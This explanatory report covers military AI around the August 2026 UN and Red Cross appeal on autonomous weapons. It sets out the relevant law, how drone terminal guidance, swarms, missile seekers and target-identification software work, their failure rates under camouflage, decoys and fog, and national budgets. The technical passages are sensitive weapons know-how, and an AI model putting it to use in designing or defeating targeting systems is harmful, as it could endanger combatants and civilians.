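# Military AI in the United States, China, Ukraine and India at the time of the August 2026 UN warning on autonomous weapons

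## What did the UN and the Red Cross warn of, and what was reported about the four countries?

An autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces have had simple ones for decades, such as the guns that defend warships against incoming missiles. Since 2014, governments have discussed in Geneva whether these weapons need their own rules. Much of the argument is about how much human control the rules should require. Human control means a person's ability to understand, decide on, limit and stop a use of force.

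On 25 August 2026 António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), made a joint appeal on autonomous weapons, asking states to start negotiating a legally binding treaty immediately. "We are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line," they wrote in the text the ICRC published, referring to the autonomous targeting of humans by machines. Alongside the warning, the Indian broadcaster WION reported that the United States, China, Ukraine and India were investing heavily in autonomous drones, smart missiles, battlefield surveillance and target identification.

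Guterres and Spoljaric's appeal was about one class of weapon. The four kinds of technology in the WION report overlap with that class but also include a lot of equipment that leaves the choice of target to a person. The spending in the report is therefore not a direct measure of the danger described in the appeal.

### From the first appeal to the second

Guterres and Spoljaric had made their first appeal on 5 October 2023 in ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, which urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026. Global Issues reported the appeal the same day in *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Guterres and Spoljaric argued that new rules would settle differences between states over how the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons. That law already forbids some weapons and limits the use of all others, and people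 remain accountable for breaking it. They also worried that autonomous weapons could make governments more willing to go to war by making attacks seem less risky for soldiers and civilians.

By August 2026 the deadline year was more than half gone and negotiations on a treaty had not begun. Discussions had. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on particular kinds of arms, where a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), made up of state delegates, drafts possible rules. Mélanie Régimbal, who heads the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office, told journalists on the day of the appeal that the group would finish its task the following week and had agreed to identify elements for a possible treaty, according to UN Geneva's summary of the briefing. The second appeal contains no new date for finishing a treaty. It has a place for starting one: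 the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, where states could decide to move from discussion to negotiation. (They settled for two more years of discussions, as The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* (2026) reported.)

According to Guterres and Spoljaric, the main change in three years was that weapons technology had advanced faster than the rules, widening the gap between what weapons can do and what the law specifically limits. They said advanced technology on current battlefields was adding to the danger for civilians, and that responsibility for errors and unlawful attacks would become harder to assign. They also said that scientists and engineers working on these systems had raised the alarm, a point much like one the two had made in 2023. UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls* quotes Régimbal as saying that autonomous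 capabilities are getting cheaper and that armed forces can more easily add them to weapons they already have.

The two leaders gave no figures and named no weapon or country. Their appeal is a judgement about where things are heading. It carries some weight because the ICRC has delegates in war zones. Laurent Gisel, the ICRC's head of arms and conduct of hostilities, told the same briefing that these delegates were seeing increasingly sophisticated weapons in use.

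Gisel also gave the most precise account of the evidence, saying that there was no confirmed case of anyone using a fully autonomous weapon to target human beings, but that things were moving that way. Larson (2026), in *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, quotes him as telling reporters that autonomous weapons "are already used in the battlefield". Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) therefore goes too far in reporting that the two organisations had not confirmed any battlefield use of autonomous weapons, since only direct use against people was unconfirmed.

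### What the Red Cross wants prohibited

Headlines about "killer robots" suggest a campaign to ban every autonomous weapon. Gisel said plainly that the ICRC was not asking for that. It wants states to prohibit two kinds:

- unpredictable autonomous weapons, where the operators cannot adequately anticipate the effects of the force they unleash
- anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which specifically target human beings rather than objects such as vehicles or other weapons

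The 2023 appeal gives autonomous weapons controlled by machine learning as an example of unpredictability. In machine learning, software derives its behaviour from training data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Guterres and Spoljaric called it "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". That is a bit strong, because engineers choose the data, can test the result, and can often say how frequently it errs under conditions like those of the test. But a battlefield may not resemble the test, and then the measured error rate is a poor guide to what will happen. If a treaty treated machine learning as unpredictable in itself, the prohibition would cover any autonomous weapon that relies on it to recognise targets, but it would not cover some of them if the standard were whether operators can foresee the effects in a given setting.

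The ICRC wants limits on the use of all other autonomous weapons. States would restrict where a weapon may operate, for how long, against what types of target and with how much force. People would have to be able to supervise it, intervene in time and switch it off. The limits might work together as they do for a ship's defensive gun, which fires at fast incoming missiles in a small zone around the ship during an alert, and which a sailor can shut down. Gisel cited ship defences as a long-standing kind of autonomous weapon and noted that they had led to deaths or injuries among combatants.

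Guterres has used more sweeping language. Régimbal restated his position in Geneva, saying that machines that can pick or attack targets and kill people with no human control or judgement are "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and that international law should prohibit them. An autonomous weapon that attacks military trucks with drivers in them targets an object, so it falls outside the ICRC's anti-personnel category. If its effects are predictable, the ICRC's scheme would restrict it rather than prohibit it. But it would certainly take lives, and whether Guterres's formula forbids it depends on whether a commander who set the area, the duration and the target type has exercised "human control". States have not agreed on that.

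### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to new weapons as it does to existing ones. Three of its duties matter most here. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilian ones and aim only at fighters and military objects. Their attack must be proportionate, meaning that the civilian harm they expect must not be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. They must also take precautions, such as checking what the target is, choosing means that spare civilians where they can, and calling off the attack if the target is not what they thought.

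All of these call for judgement about a particular situation, and Gisel argues that situations change. A soldier who was a lawful target a minute ago may surrender or be wounded, and the law then protects that soldier from attack. Civilians may walk into the area, or the weapon may meet something that nobody anticipated. The person about to fire a rifle is the one who has to notice such a change. With an autonomous weapon, someone makes the legal judgement at activation, perhaps long before the weapon attacks, and nobody will revise that judgement unless someone is watching.

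This explains why the restrictions limit the area and time in which a weapon can operate. A commander can predict with some confidence what will be in a patch of open sea for the next ten minutes, but with much less confidence what will be in a town over the next six hours. Tight limits don't make the machine any better at telling a wounded soldier from a fighting one, but they reduce the chance that it will need to make that distinction. They help least with weapons that target people, because people can surrender or be injured anywhere at any time. This is presumably part of why the ICRC wants those weapons prohibited outright.

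Some governments doubt the need for new rules. In 2025, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that the United States was not convinced that existing law was insufficient. The spokesperson also suggested that autonomous weapons might pose less risk to civilians than conventional ones.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and decision-support systems

Lethal autonomous weapons have no internationally accepted definition, as an explainer from the Indian news site Onmanorama (2025) noted. The working definition at the start of this section is close to the one the UN and the ICRC use. A mousetrap follows the same logic, as does a landmine. A person sets the trap and walks away, and any animal that touches it, whether a mouse or a pet hamster, releases the spring. The person decided that something would be hit, and roughly where, but not what or when.

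A semi-autonomous weapon performs some steps itself but strikes only a target that a person has chosen. Many drones in Ukraine work this way. An operator picks out a vehicle through the drone's camera and software flies the last stretch, which helps if jamming cuts the radio link. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that AI in Ukrainian systems improves particular functions, such as recognising targets, tracking them and navigating the final approach. The systems typically do not carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and engaging targets on their own. In its report on the August appeal, The Irish Times (2026) linked the mounting concern ahead of the Geneva talks to AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons.

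A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions for people to approve or reject. The Arms Control Association (2026) describes a current military example, the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to help identify targets in Iran during the American and Israeli airstrikes that began in February 2026. *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, published by the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), lists the concern that people may defer too readily to software that recommends strikes.

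Whether a weapon is called semi-autonomous or autonomous depends as much on how it is used as on its design. Gisel pointed out that some systems can run either under remote control or autonomously. The same drone might therefore be semi-autonomous on one mission and autonomous on the next, with no visible difference. This makes it hard to verify a treaty or to classify a programme from a brochure.

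AI and autonomy are different, though news reports often conflate them. Autonomy concerns who or what chooses the target after a weapon is activated, so a landmine is fully autonomous even though it contains no AI. AI is one technique for processing information, and Maven uses a great deal of it without firing any weapons. The distinction came up in Geneva when a journalist asked about an AI-guided drone that had reportedly killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July. *UN, Red Cross heads warn autonomous weapons* (Louis, 2026) also mentions the case. Régimbal and Gisel would not comment on the strike. Régimbal replied that an autonomous weapon could use AI but that the two were not the same, and Gisel added that a system can be autonomous without AI.

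Still, AI has made an old category of weapon an urgent subject. A mine can respond only to something crude, such as pressure. A ship's gun responds to a fast object on radar, in a setting where few harmless objects look like that. Software trained on images can respond to the appearance of a truck or a person, so a weapon that carries it can search places where civilians live. Gisel said the ICRC was particularly concerned about this trend because operators may find the more complex software harder to understand and predict.

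### WION's list

WION's four technologies fall into different categories under these definitions. Battlefield surveillance and target identification are mostly decision support, at least while people still approve the strikes. "Smart missile" has no fixed technical meaning, but it usually refers to a missile that steers itself towards a target somebody has chosen, which makes it semi-autonomous. Some missiles can also search for a target of a given type. "Autonomous drone" can mean a drone that picks its own targets or merely one that flies without a pilot. A country could therefore spend heavily on all four technologies without fielding the kind of weapon that Guterres and Spoljaric want prohibited.

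The surveillance and identification software is also relevant to human control. According to Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026), Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, told journalists in October that human judgement was playing a smaller part across military work, from intelligence analysis and target identification to drone operations. This is partly because the time between identifying a target and striking it is getting shorter. A person who has a few seconds to approve a machine's proposal may be only formally in charge.

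The four countries are a news selection, not a ranking. Guterres and Spoljaric did not single out any country, and Régimbal told the Geneva briefing that the risks were global and extended beyond the most technologically advanced armies. Other states with large programmes include Russia, Israel and South Korea. In remarks carried by UN Geneva (2025), Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch named all three, along with the United States and China, as heavy investors in autonomous weapons. She did not mention Ukraine or India there.

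Russia is the most notable country missing from WION's four. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Defence and artificial intelligence* (2025) describes China and the United States as competing for the lead in military AI, with Russia also investing heavily. Dawn reported that, by the count of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on risks from AI, Russian forces had sent some 3,000 Veter drones to Ukraine by May 2025. The institute says these drones can detect and engage targets autonomously, but that does not show how Russian crews have used them. Ukraine, the only one of the four countries fighting a full-scale war at home, is therefore developing its own systems against an opponent that may already have autonomous weapons in the field.

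## How do AI drones, smart missiles, surveillance and target identification work?

The four technologies on WION's list share most of their steps. The software works out its location, finds and classifies objects, selects one, and then either steers towards it or reports it to someone. A person can intervene at only some of these steps.

### Drones

Many of the drones at the front in Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone's camera. The pilot depends on a radio link for the video and the controls. Many larger drones also need satellite signals to determine their position. Jammers drown out both kinds of signal by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies.

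A drone that loses satellite signals can estimate its position with its camera. Software tracks how features on the ground, such as a road junction, shift from one frame to the next, and calculates how far the drone has moved. Small errors add up, so some drones also compare the camera's view with satellite images loaded before the flight, and correct their position when they find a match. Navigating by camera is harder from greater heights. CSIS reports that drones made by Skydio, an American manufacturer, could at first do it only below 30 metres, because the ground offered too few distinct features from higher up, and that the company later raised the limit to 300 metres. People still plan the route, and if the drone only flies itself to a point on the map and waits there for its pilot, people also still make every decision about using force.

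The next step is object detection, in which software examines each video frame and draws boxes around anything that resembles the categories in its training images. Each box gets a label and a confidence score, such as "truck, 0.83", and engineers set the minimum score for a box to appear. The software then follows each box from frame to frame. Automatic target recognition is the military term for software that classifies objects in sensor data as targets or non-targets. The pilot can ignore any of the boxes and has good reason to check them, because the label "truck" does not identify whose truck it is or who is inside.

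Target lock gives software more control by letting it steer the drone during the last stretch of flight before impact, which is called terminal guidance. In one widely used Ukrainian module that CSIS describes, the pilot finds the target on the screen and switches on the lock. The software then finds the same patch of the image in each new frame and steers the drone towards it. The pilot can still make small corrections while the radio link works, but if the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack.

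A simple lock tracks a patch of the image by its appearance and does not need to identify the object. If smoke or shadow changes the patch, the lock can jump to something else. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage of a Russian Lancet-3, a loitering munition (an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes). The drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, but swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

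Estimates of how well terminal guidance works in ordinary use differ. CSIS puts the success rate of strikes at around 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% with it. These figures come from a study based on interviews with officers and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial, and a hit within a "reasonable radius" counts as good enough. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War called the technology "raw" after almost two years of testing. The manufacturer said that it had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away, whereas CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat. The two sources are probably describing different cameras, and the lower figure seems the safer guide for a cheap drone with a poor analogue picture.

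### Why jamming pushes designers towards autonomy

CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a valuable vehicle or gun within a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A pilot therefore loses the link to the drone in the final seconds, when steering matters most. Hills and buildings can also cut the link as the drone descends. Even a working link may have a delay of two to three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres.

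A drone that locks onto its target from outside the jammed area needs no link to its operator for the rest of the flight. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes a pilot on a strike 20 kilometres away against what appeared to be a tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, mentions a drone that can complete its attack after losing all contact with its operator.

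A person still chooses the target of a semi-autonomous drone. But if jamming covers the whole area where targets might be, the pilot has no picture to choose from, and the drone is useless unless software chooses the target. Letting software choose makes the drone an autonomous weapon, even if its designer was only trying to solve a radio problem. A person would also use the radio link to stop an attack, so designing a drone to work without the link removes some human control as well as the vulnerability to jamming.

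Some drones are immune to radio jamming because they trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the picture and the commands. The pilot keeps control until impact, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. According to the Institute for the Study of War, both Russia and Ukraine turned to scaling up cable-guided drones when machine vision proved difficult.

### How a swarm shares out tasks

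A swarm is a group of drones that divide tasks and coordinate among themselves instead of each having its own pilot. According to the US Government Accountability Office, quoted in Kyiv Post, swarms use algorithms, local sensing and communication to "synchronize multiple drones to achieve a goal".

Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes how three drones work together. The operator sets a target zone. A reconnaissance drone maps the route, and the two drones carrying bombs determine between themselves which will drop first and when. If one drone runs low on power, the others adjust.

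Software can divide such tasks among drones in several ways. One textbook method works like an auction. Each drone calculates what a task would require, for example in battery charge, and sends that number to the others. The drone with the lowest number takes the task. If a drone crashes, the rest run the auction again. No single drone has to lead, so the group can continue after losing any one of them.

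If every drone in a group sends messages to every other drone, radio traffic grows much faster than the number of drones. Three drones exchange 6 messages in each round, 25 exchange 600, and 100 exchange 9,900. Firstpost reports that early versions of the Ukrainian software overloaded their networks with shared data. Users of the software typically fly three drones at a time and have flown up to eight, while tests have reached 25. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, did not consider this a swarm in the strict sense.

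The software cut the crew for a mission from nine people to three. Firstpost reports that the drones attacked "without direct human intervention", but also that the company behind the software says humans authorise the strikes. Both can be true if an operator authorises strikes within a zone at the start rather than approving each bomb. In that case, the operator has much more control over what is hit when the zone is a single trench than when it is a village.

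### How a missile seeker differs from a map reference

The simplest kind of precision missile flies to fixed coordinates that planners load into it, steering by satellite signals and its own motion sensors. It doesn't observe the target, so if a military truck has left the spot and a bus has parked there, the missile hits the bus.

A seeker is a sensor in the missile, such as a radar, a heat sensor or a camera, that looks for the target itself. In outline, a missile with a recognising seeker works like this:

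1. Before launch, people load a search area and a description of the target, perhaps the outline of a type of ship or an image of a particular building.
2. The missile flies to the area much as a coordinate-guided missile would.
3. The seeker scans the area and picks out objects that stand out from the background.
4. Software compares each object with the stored description and gives it a score.
5. If the best score is high enough, the missile locks on and steers towards that object, following it if it moves.

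CSIS describes the comparison in general terms as matching sensor data against known templates or models of behaviour. The long-range drones described above also compare sensor data with stored data, but they match terrain to work out their own position, whereas a seeker has to identify the target. An error in terrain matching sends the weapon off course, while a seeker's error sends it accurately into the wrong object.

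The comparison is hard because the same object can look very different. A ship's outline from the side differs from its outline from the bow, and a tank changes shape when its turret turns. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software that recognises objects in radar images, lists changes of pose, partial concealment and electronic jamming among the conditions such software must withstand. Engineers can allow for these conditions by accepting looser matches, but the software may then mistake a freighter for a warship.

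Most human control over a missile's target comes before launch. With some missiles, the crew points the seeker at one object and confirms the lock before firing. With others, the crew specifies only an area and a type of target, and the seeker selects an individual object after launch, which makes the missile an autonomous weapon. A radio link can let an operator check the seeker's picture and redirect or abort the missile, but without a link, no one can intervene after firing.

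### From many sensors to a list of targets

Surveillance software takes in drone video, satellite images, sound recordings, intercepted calls and written reports. It first aligns them by time and location, then has to work out which ones concern the same thing. For example, a drone might film a vehicle at the edge of a wood while a microphone picks up an engine nearby and a soldier reports "armour near the trees". Combining such reports into one picture is called sensor fusion. The software can wrongly merge reports about two vehicles into one that doesn't exist but seems well supported by evidence, or count one vehicle several times because it fails to link the reports about it.

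CSIS describes a fast example of data fusion, a Ukrainian phone app that civilians use to report missiles and drones overhead. The software estimates each object's likely path, and the data reaches a map for air defence officers within two to seven seconds.

The software next classifies each object, as a drone does, but with more kinds of evidence. For example, a thermal image can show that someone drove a parked vehicle recently because its engine is still warm. The software then ranks the objects. CSIS lists threat level, closeness to friendly forces and the aims of the mission as possible criteria. Someone has to decide how much weight each criterion gets, and that choice affects every list the software produces. A nearby clinic lowers a target's rank only if someone has entered the clinic in the data and given it weight in the ranking.

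At the end of the process, an officer receives a list of possible targets. The officer can reject an entry, ask for the underlying images or send a drone to take another look. CSIS describes drone operators doing this last check on locations that software has extracted from messages and intercepted calls. The officer can do much less about anything the software missed or ranked too low to display.

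Time limits all of these checks. In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy says that US forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although many officers would have shared the work.

### Why most flags can be wrong

In a hypothetical example, software scans 1,000 objects, 10 of which are real targets. It finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects.

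Among 1,000 objects that include 10 targets, the system flags an average of 9.5 targets and 19.8 other objects, which is 2% of the remaining 990. About 32% of the 29.3 flags are therefore correct, and an officer who approved the whole list would be wrong about two times in three.

The software is no worse than advertised. Harmless objects outnumber targets by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the targets do. If *b* is the share of objects that are targets, *h* the share of targets that the software finds and *f* the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, then:

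share of flags that are right = (*b* × *h*) / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

With the same software, the result changes a great deal as targets become more common:

| Real targets among 1,000 objects | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 19.98 | 5% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |

The bottom row resembles a column of tanks crossing an empty plain, while the top row resembles a few fighters' vehicles in a city full of cars. Software tested on a range with plenty of targets can therefore achieve a high share of correct flags that it would not reach in a town.

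Engineers can require a higher confidence score before the software flags anything. Suppose it then finds only 80% of the targets but wrongly flags just 0.5% of the rest. The list has 8 correct flags and about 5 false ones, so about 62% of the flags are right. But the software now misses two targets per scan, compared with about one every two scans before.

A second sensor can help more. If it has the original error rates and checks every flag independently, about 9 correct flags and 0.4 false ones remain, so 96% of the list is right. This is the best argument for sensor fusion, but it holds only if the two sensors' errors are independent. Fog can degrade two cameras at once, and a good decoy may fool both a camera and a heat sensor.

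### How recognition fails outside the conditions it learned

Error rates change in the field, unlike in the example. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 measured how much the performance of recognition software changes. All used research software, since armies seldom publish error rates for weapons in service. Four come from teams at or led by TNO, a Dutch research organisation.

Most of the tests report mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. The score rises when software finds more objects, labels them correctly and draws tight boxes around them, and it falls with false detections. A score of 60 does not mean that the software found 60% of the targets. Scores from different sets of images aren't directly comparable, so the change within each test matters most.

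**Camouflage.** *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector trained on 360 pictures of military vehicles without camouflage. It scored 86.6 on new pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 pictures of camouflaged ones. The score was lowest, at 54.1, for vehicles covered with foliage. The pictures were close-ups in which the vehicles mostly remained plainly visible, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart, not finding them. Using an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures raised the score to 69.9. Adding black bars instead raised it to 62.6, so part of the weakness was evidently that the original training pictures didn't include partly hidden vehicles.

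**Decoys.** The evidence on decoys is thinner. CSIS reports that both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake artillery, which confuse algorithms as well as people. The same study also credits AI with countering decoys, and it gives no error rates for either claim. In the illustrative list, if 20 of the 990 harmless objects were inflatable tanks and the software flagged half of them, the share of correct flags would fall from 32% to 24%.

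*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested software that spots drones from the ground, as air defences need to do. It added ten levels of artificial fog to the same video frames, so that only visibility changed. The detector's score fell by 96% between clear air and the thickest fog, with most of the loss in light to moderate fog. Training on foggy images raised the score by up to 32 points but lowered it by 9.1% in clear air, and the score still collapsed in the thickest fog. The experiment may overstate the effect of fog, because the artificial fog was thickest in the centre of the picture, where the camera operators had kept most of the drones.

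In *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), which tested drone detection, snow reduced performance more than fog, and fog more than rain, across several versions of a popular detector.

van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, offer a clue to why. They covered pictures of 18 types of military vehicle with grey shapes and asked models that match images with text to name the vehicle. With about 80% of the picture hidden, solid vertical bars cost one model 21.6 percentage points of accuracy, and simulated streaks of rain cost it 60.2. Bars leave whole pieces of the vehicle in view, such as a wheel or part of a turret. Streaks and flakes break up every piece.

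They also found that extra training on military vehicles raised one model's accuracy on clean pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%, but reduced the share of that accuracy it kept in snow from 54% to 36%. Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy across all snow levels of about 30% before the training and 32% after it. The training therefore made the model much better on clean pictures but hardly any better in snow, so a clean test could easily mislead a buyer.

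**Unfamiliar scenes.** In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on three collections of heat images taken by drones. It scored 63.3 on new images from those collections, 50.8 on a fourth collection with similar views and 25.6 on a fifth, filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up. Differences in difficulty between the collections explain only part of the gap, since adding real heat images from the fifth collection to the training raised the score there to 52.3.

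*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) came closest to field conditions. It tested eight families of freely available detectors on 3,316 frames from military sites in France and Norway, with snow, rain and trees obstructing the view. The detectors had never trained on military data and had only to mark people and vehicles. The best scored 29.3, and none reached 10 on small objects seen from the air, which make up much of what a surveillance drone sees. These scores are very low, but they may understate the software's usefulness a little. A box that found a tank but left out its gun barrel could lose marks, although the omission would hardly matter to an officer. The scores are also for off-the-shelf civilian software, and the study concludes that training on military images remains crucial.

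Performance also depends on the choice of detector. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested software that detects landmines lying on the surface. Every detector did worse on unfamiliar scenes, but the score of the one that declined least fell only from 88.0 to 79.9.

Images of a new area help detectors work there, even when the images are only roughly labelled. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), Fang, Jeon and colleagues trained four detectors on aerial photographs of New Zealand and tested them on photographs of Utah, where they scored between 53.1 and 63.2. The team then used photographs of Utah labelled only for whether they contained a vehicle to generate artificial training images, and the scores rose to between 68.8 and 75.4. Images of enemy-held ground are harder for an army to collect, and the enemy can quickly change its camouflage,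 which is why, according to CSIS, Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their software on new battlefield data.

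## How much were the four countries spending, and can the sums be compared?

Only the United States publishes a total for what its armed forces want to spend on autonomous systems. China gives no figure for military AI, Ukraine's clearest figure is for drones, and India has disclosed one small AI fund. Most of the American money that made headlines in 2026 had been requested from Congress but not approved.

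### The American budget in force in August 2026

The American fiscal year begins in October, so fiscal 2026 was still running when Guterres and Spoljaric made their appeal. The Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, had $1,009.1 billion for the year, according to its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). Congress provided $857.6 billion of this through the annual budget. The other $151.5 billion came from a 2025 law that Republicans passed through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes.

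The Pentagon had requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, or 1.3% of that total. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* reported that autonomy had its own category in the budget for the first time. The request included $9.4 billion for uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground vehicles.

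It is hard to establish how much of this Congress granted. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) describes an analysis that searched budget documents for the words "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated". Such a search includes a drone that a pilot steers all the way to the target, but misses a missile that finds its own target if the documents describe it in other words.

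### The 2027 request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027. The request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. DAWG received $225.9 million in 2026 (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, 2026), so the request would increase its budget about 240-fold.

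Three nearly identical sums appear in coverage of this request, and they are easy to confuse:

- $54.6 billion is the whole request for DAWG.
- $53.6 billion is the part of it that the Pentagon hoped to get through reconciliation, under the name Drone Dominance.
- $54.0 billion is the request for autonomous and remotely operated systems across all the armed forces. It includes $39.2 billion of the Drone Dominance money but leaves out defences against drones.

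Adding any of these figures together counts the same money twice. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives a larger total because it includes the defences. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) puts that total at over $74 billion.

The $58.5 billion request for AI, which has a separate heading, also covers the networks linking sensors, commanders and weapons. Most of this, $46.0 billion, would go to computing infrastructure that the Pentagon calls the AI Arsenal. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists only $29.5 billion for the same project. The paper counts purchases and research but not running costs, which may explain much of the gap. Another $2.3 billion, or 4% of the AI request, would pay for the Maven targeting software and a related network for directing fire.

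### What Congress had approved by December 2026

Congress had not passed a full-year defence budget for 2027 by early December, and none of the $53.6 billion had come through.

The Pentagon took a risk by placing nearly all of DAWG's money in a $350 billion reconciliation package. Jules Hurst, then its acting budget chief, told reporters that reconciliation money gave more flexibility over when to spend it, which suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology. The arrangement also weakens oversight. According to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, most of the package would go to accounts run by the defence secretary's office, and there is little public information on what those accounts would pay for.

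Over the summer, the House of Representatives and the Senate's armed services committee both backed DAWG's $1.0 billion in ordinary money, in bills that authorise spending but do not provide it. They took no action on the rest. House appropriators, whose bill would provide money, also chose $1.0 billion. Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) reported that several Republican lawmakers thought a $350 billion package had too little support. The House adopted a budget plan with room for $60 billion in reconciliation money for defence, and the Senate put off its vote on a similar plan.

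On 1 September the House cleared a stopgap law (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). It froze spending levels until 11 December (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). Under such a law the Pentagon can't start new programmes or raise production rates without a specific exception. If DAWG's 2026 money all came from the ordinary budget, funding at the same rate would give it about $45 million for the ten weeks from 1 October to 11 December.

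Senate appropriators proposed more in November. Their bill, summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG. If that comes on top of the $1.0 billion, DAWG would have about 18 times its 2026 budget but only 7% of what the Pentagon wanted. The committee supports steady growth in drone funding but objects to relying on one-time funding. "None will be achieved by one-time infusions of cash alone," it wrote of its priorities in the *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. On 25 November, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed a report that lawmakers still had to pass either a full-year budget or another stopgap by 11 December.

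### China

China announced a defence budget of about 1.9 trillion yuan (roughly $275 billion) for 2026. Beijing has usually divided the budget into no more than three categories: personnel, training and upkeep, and equipment. AI therefore has no separate line. Even if it did, that line would leave out work that universities and companies do for the armed forces with civilian research money.

In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University estimated China's military AI spending from purchasing records. They found 343 contracts for AI equipment among about 66,000 Chinese military records from 2020, and extrapolated to more than $1.6 billion a year. That was just under 1% of China's official defence budget for 2020. The method misses contracts that the military keeps secret, but it counts the full price of a contract as AI spending even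 if most of the money pays for a vehicle.

Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold, also at Georgetown, started from research budgets instead. In 2019 they estimated that China's public spending on defence-related AI research in 2018 was between $300 million and $2.7 billion. The range is wide mainly because they had to guess what share of broad research programmes went to AI. Both estimates are old, and military interest in AI has grown a lot since.

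China's total military spending is uncertain too, so any estimate of AI's share of it combines two uncertain figures. In its 2024 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon estimated that China actually spent $330 billion to $450 billion that year, 40 to 90% more than it announced. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated $314 billion. An American Enterprise Institute study estimated $711 billion for 2022, largely because it adjusted for lower Chinese prices.

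### Ukraine

Ukraine's parliament set aside about 2.8 trillion hryvnias, roughly $65 billion, for defence and security in its original 2026 budget, including money for the police and border guards. Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026) ranks the $54 billion American drone request above Ukraine's entire defence spending, but this is true only if Ukraine's spending is counted more narrowly. SIPRI estimates that Ukraine spent about $65 billion in 2024.

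Ukraine's budget has no single line for AI. The closest useful figure is for first-person-view drones. The defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million of them in 2025 for some 110 billion hryvnias ($2.6 billion). That was 5% of the defence and security budget parliament first passed, and about 4% after later increases. Pilots steer most of these drones, and only some carry software for the final approach, so AI accounts for an unknown and probably small part of the money.

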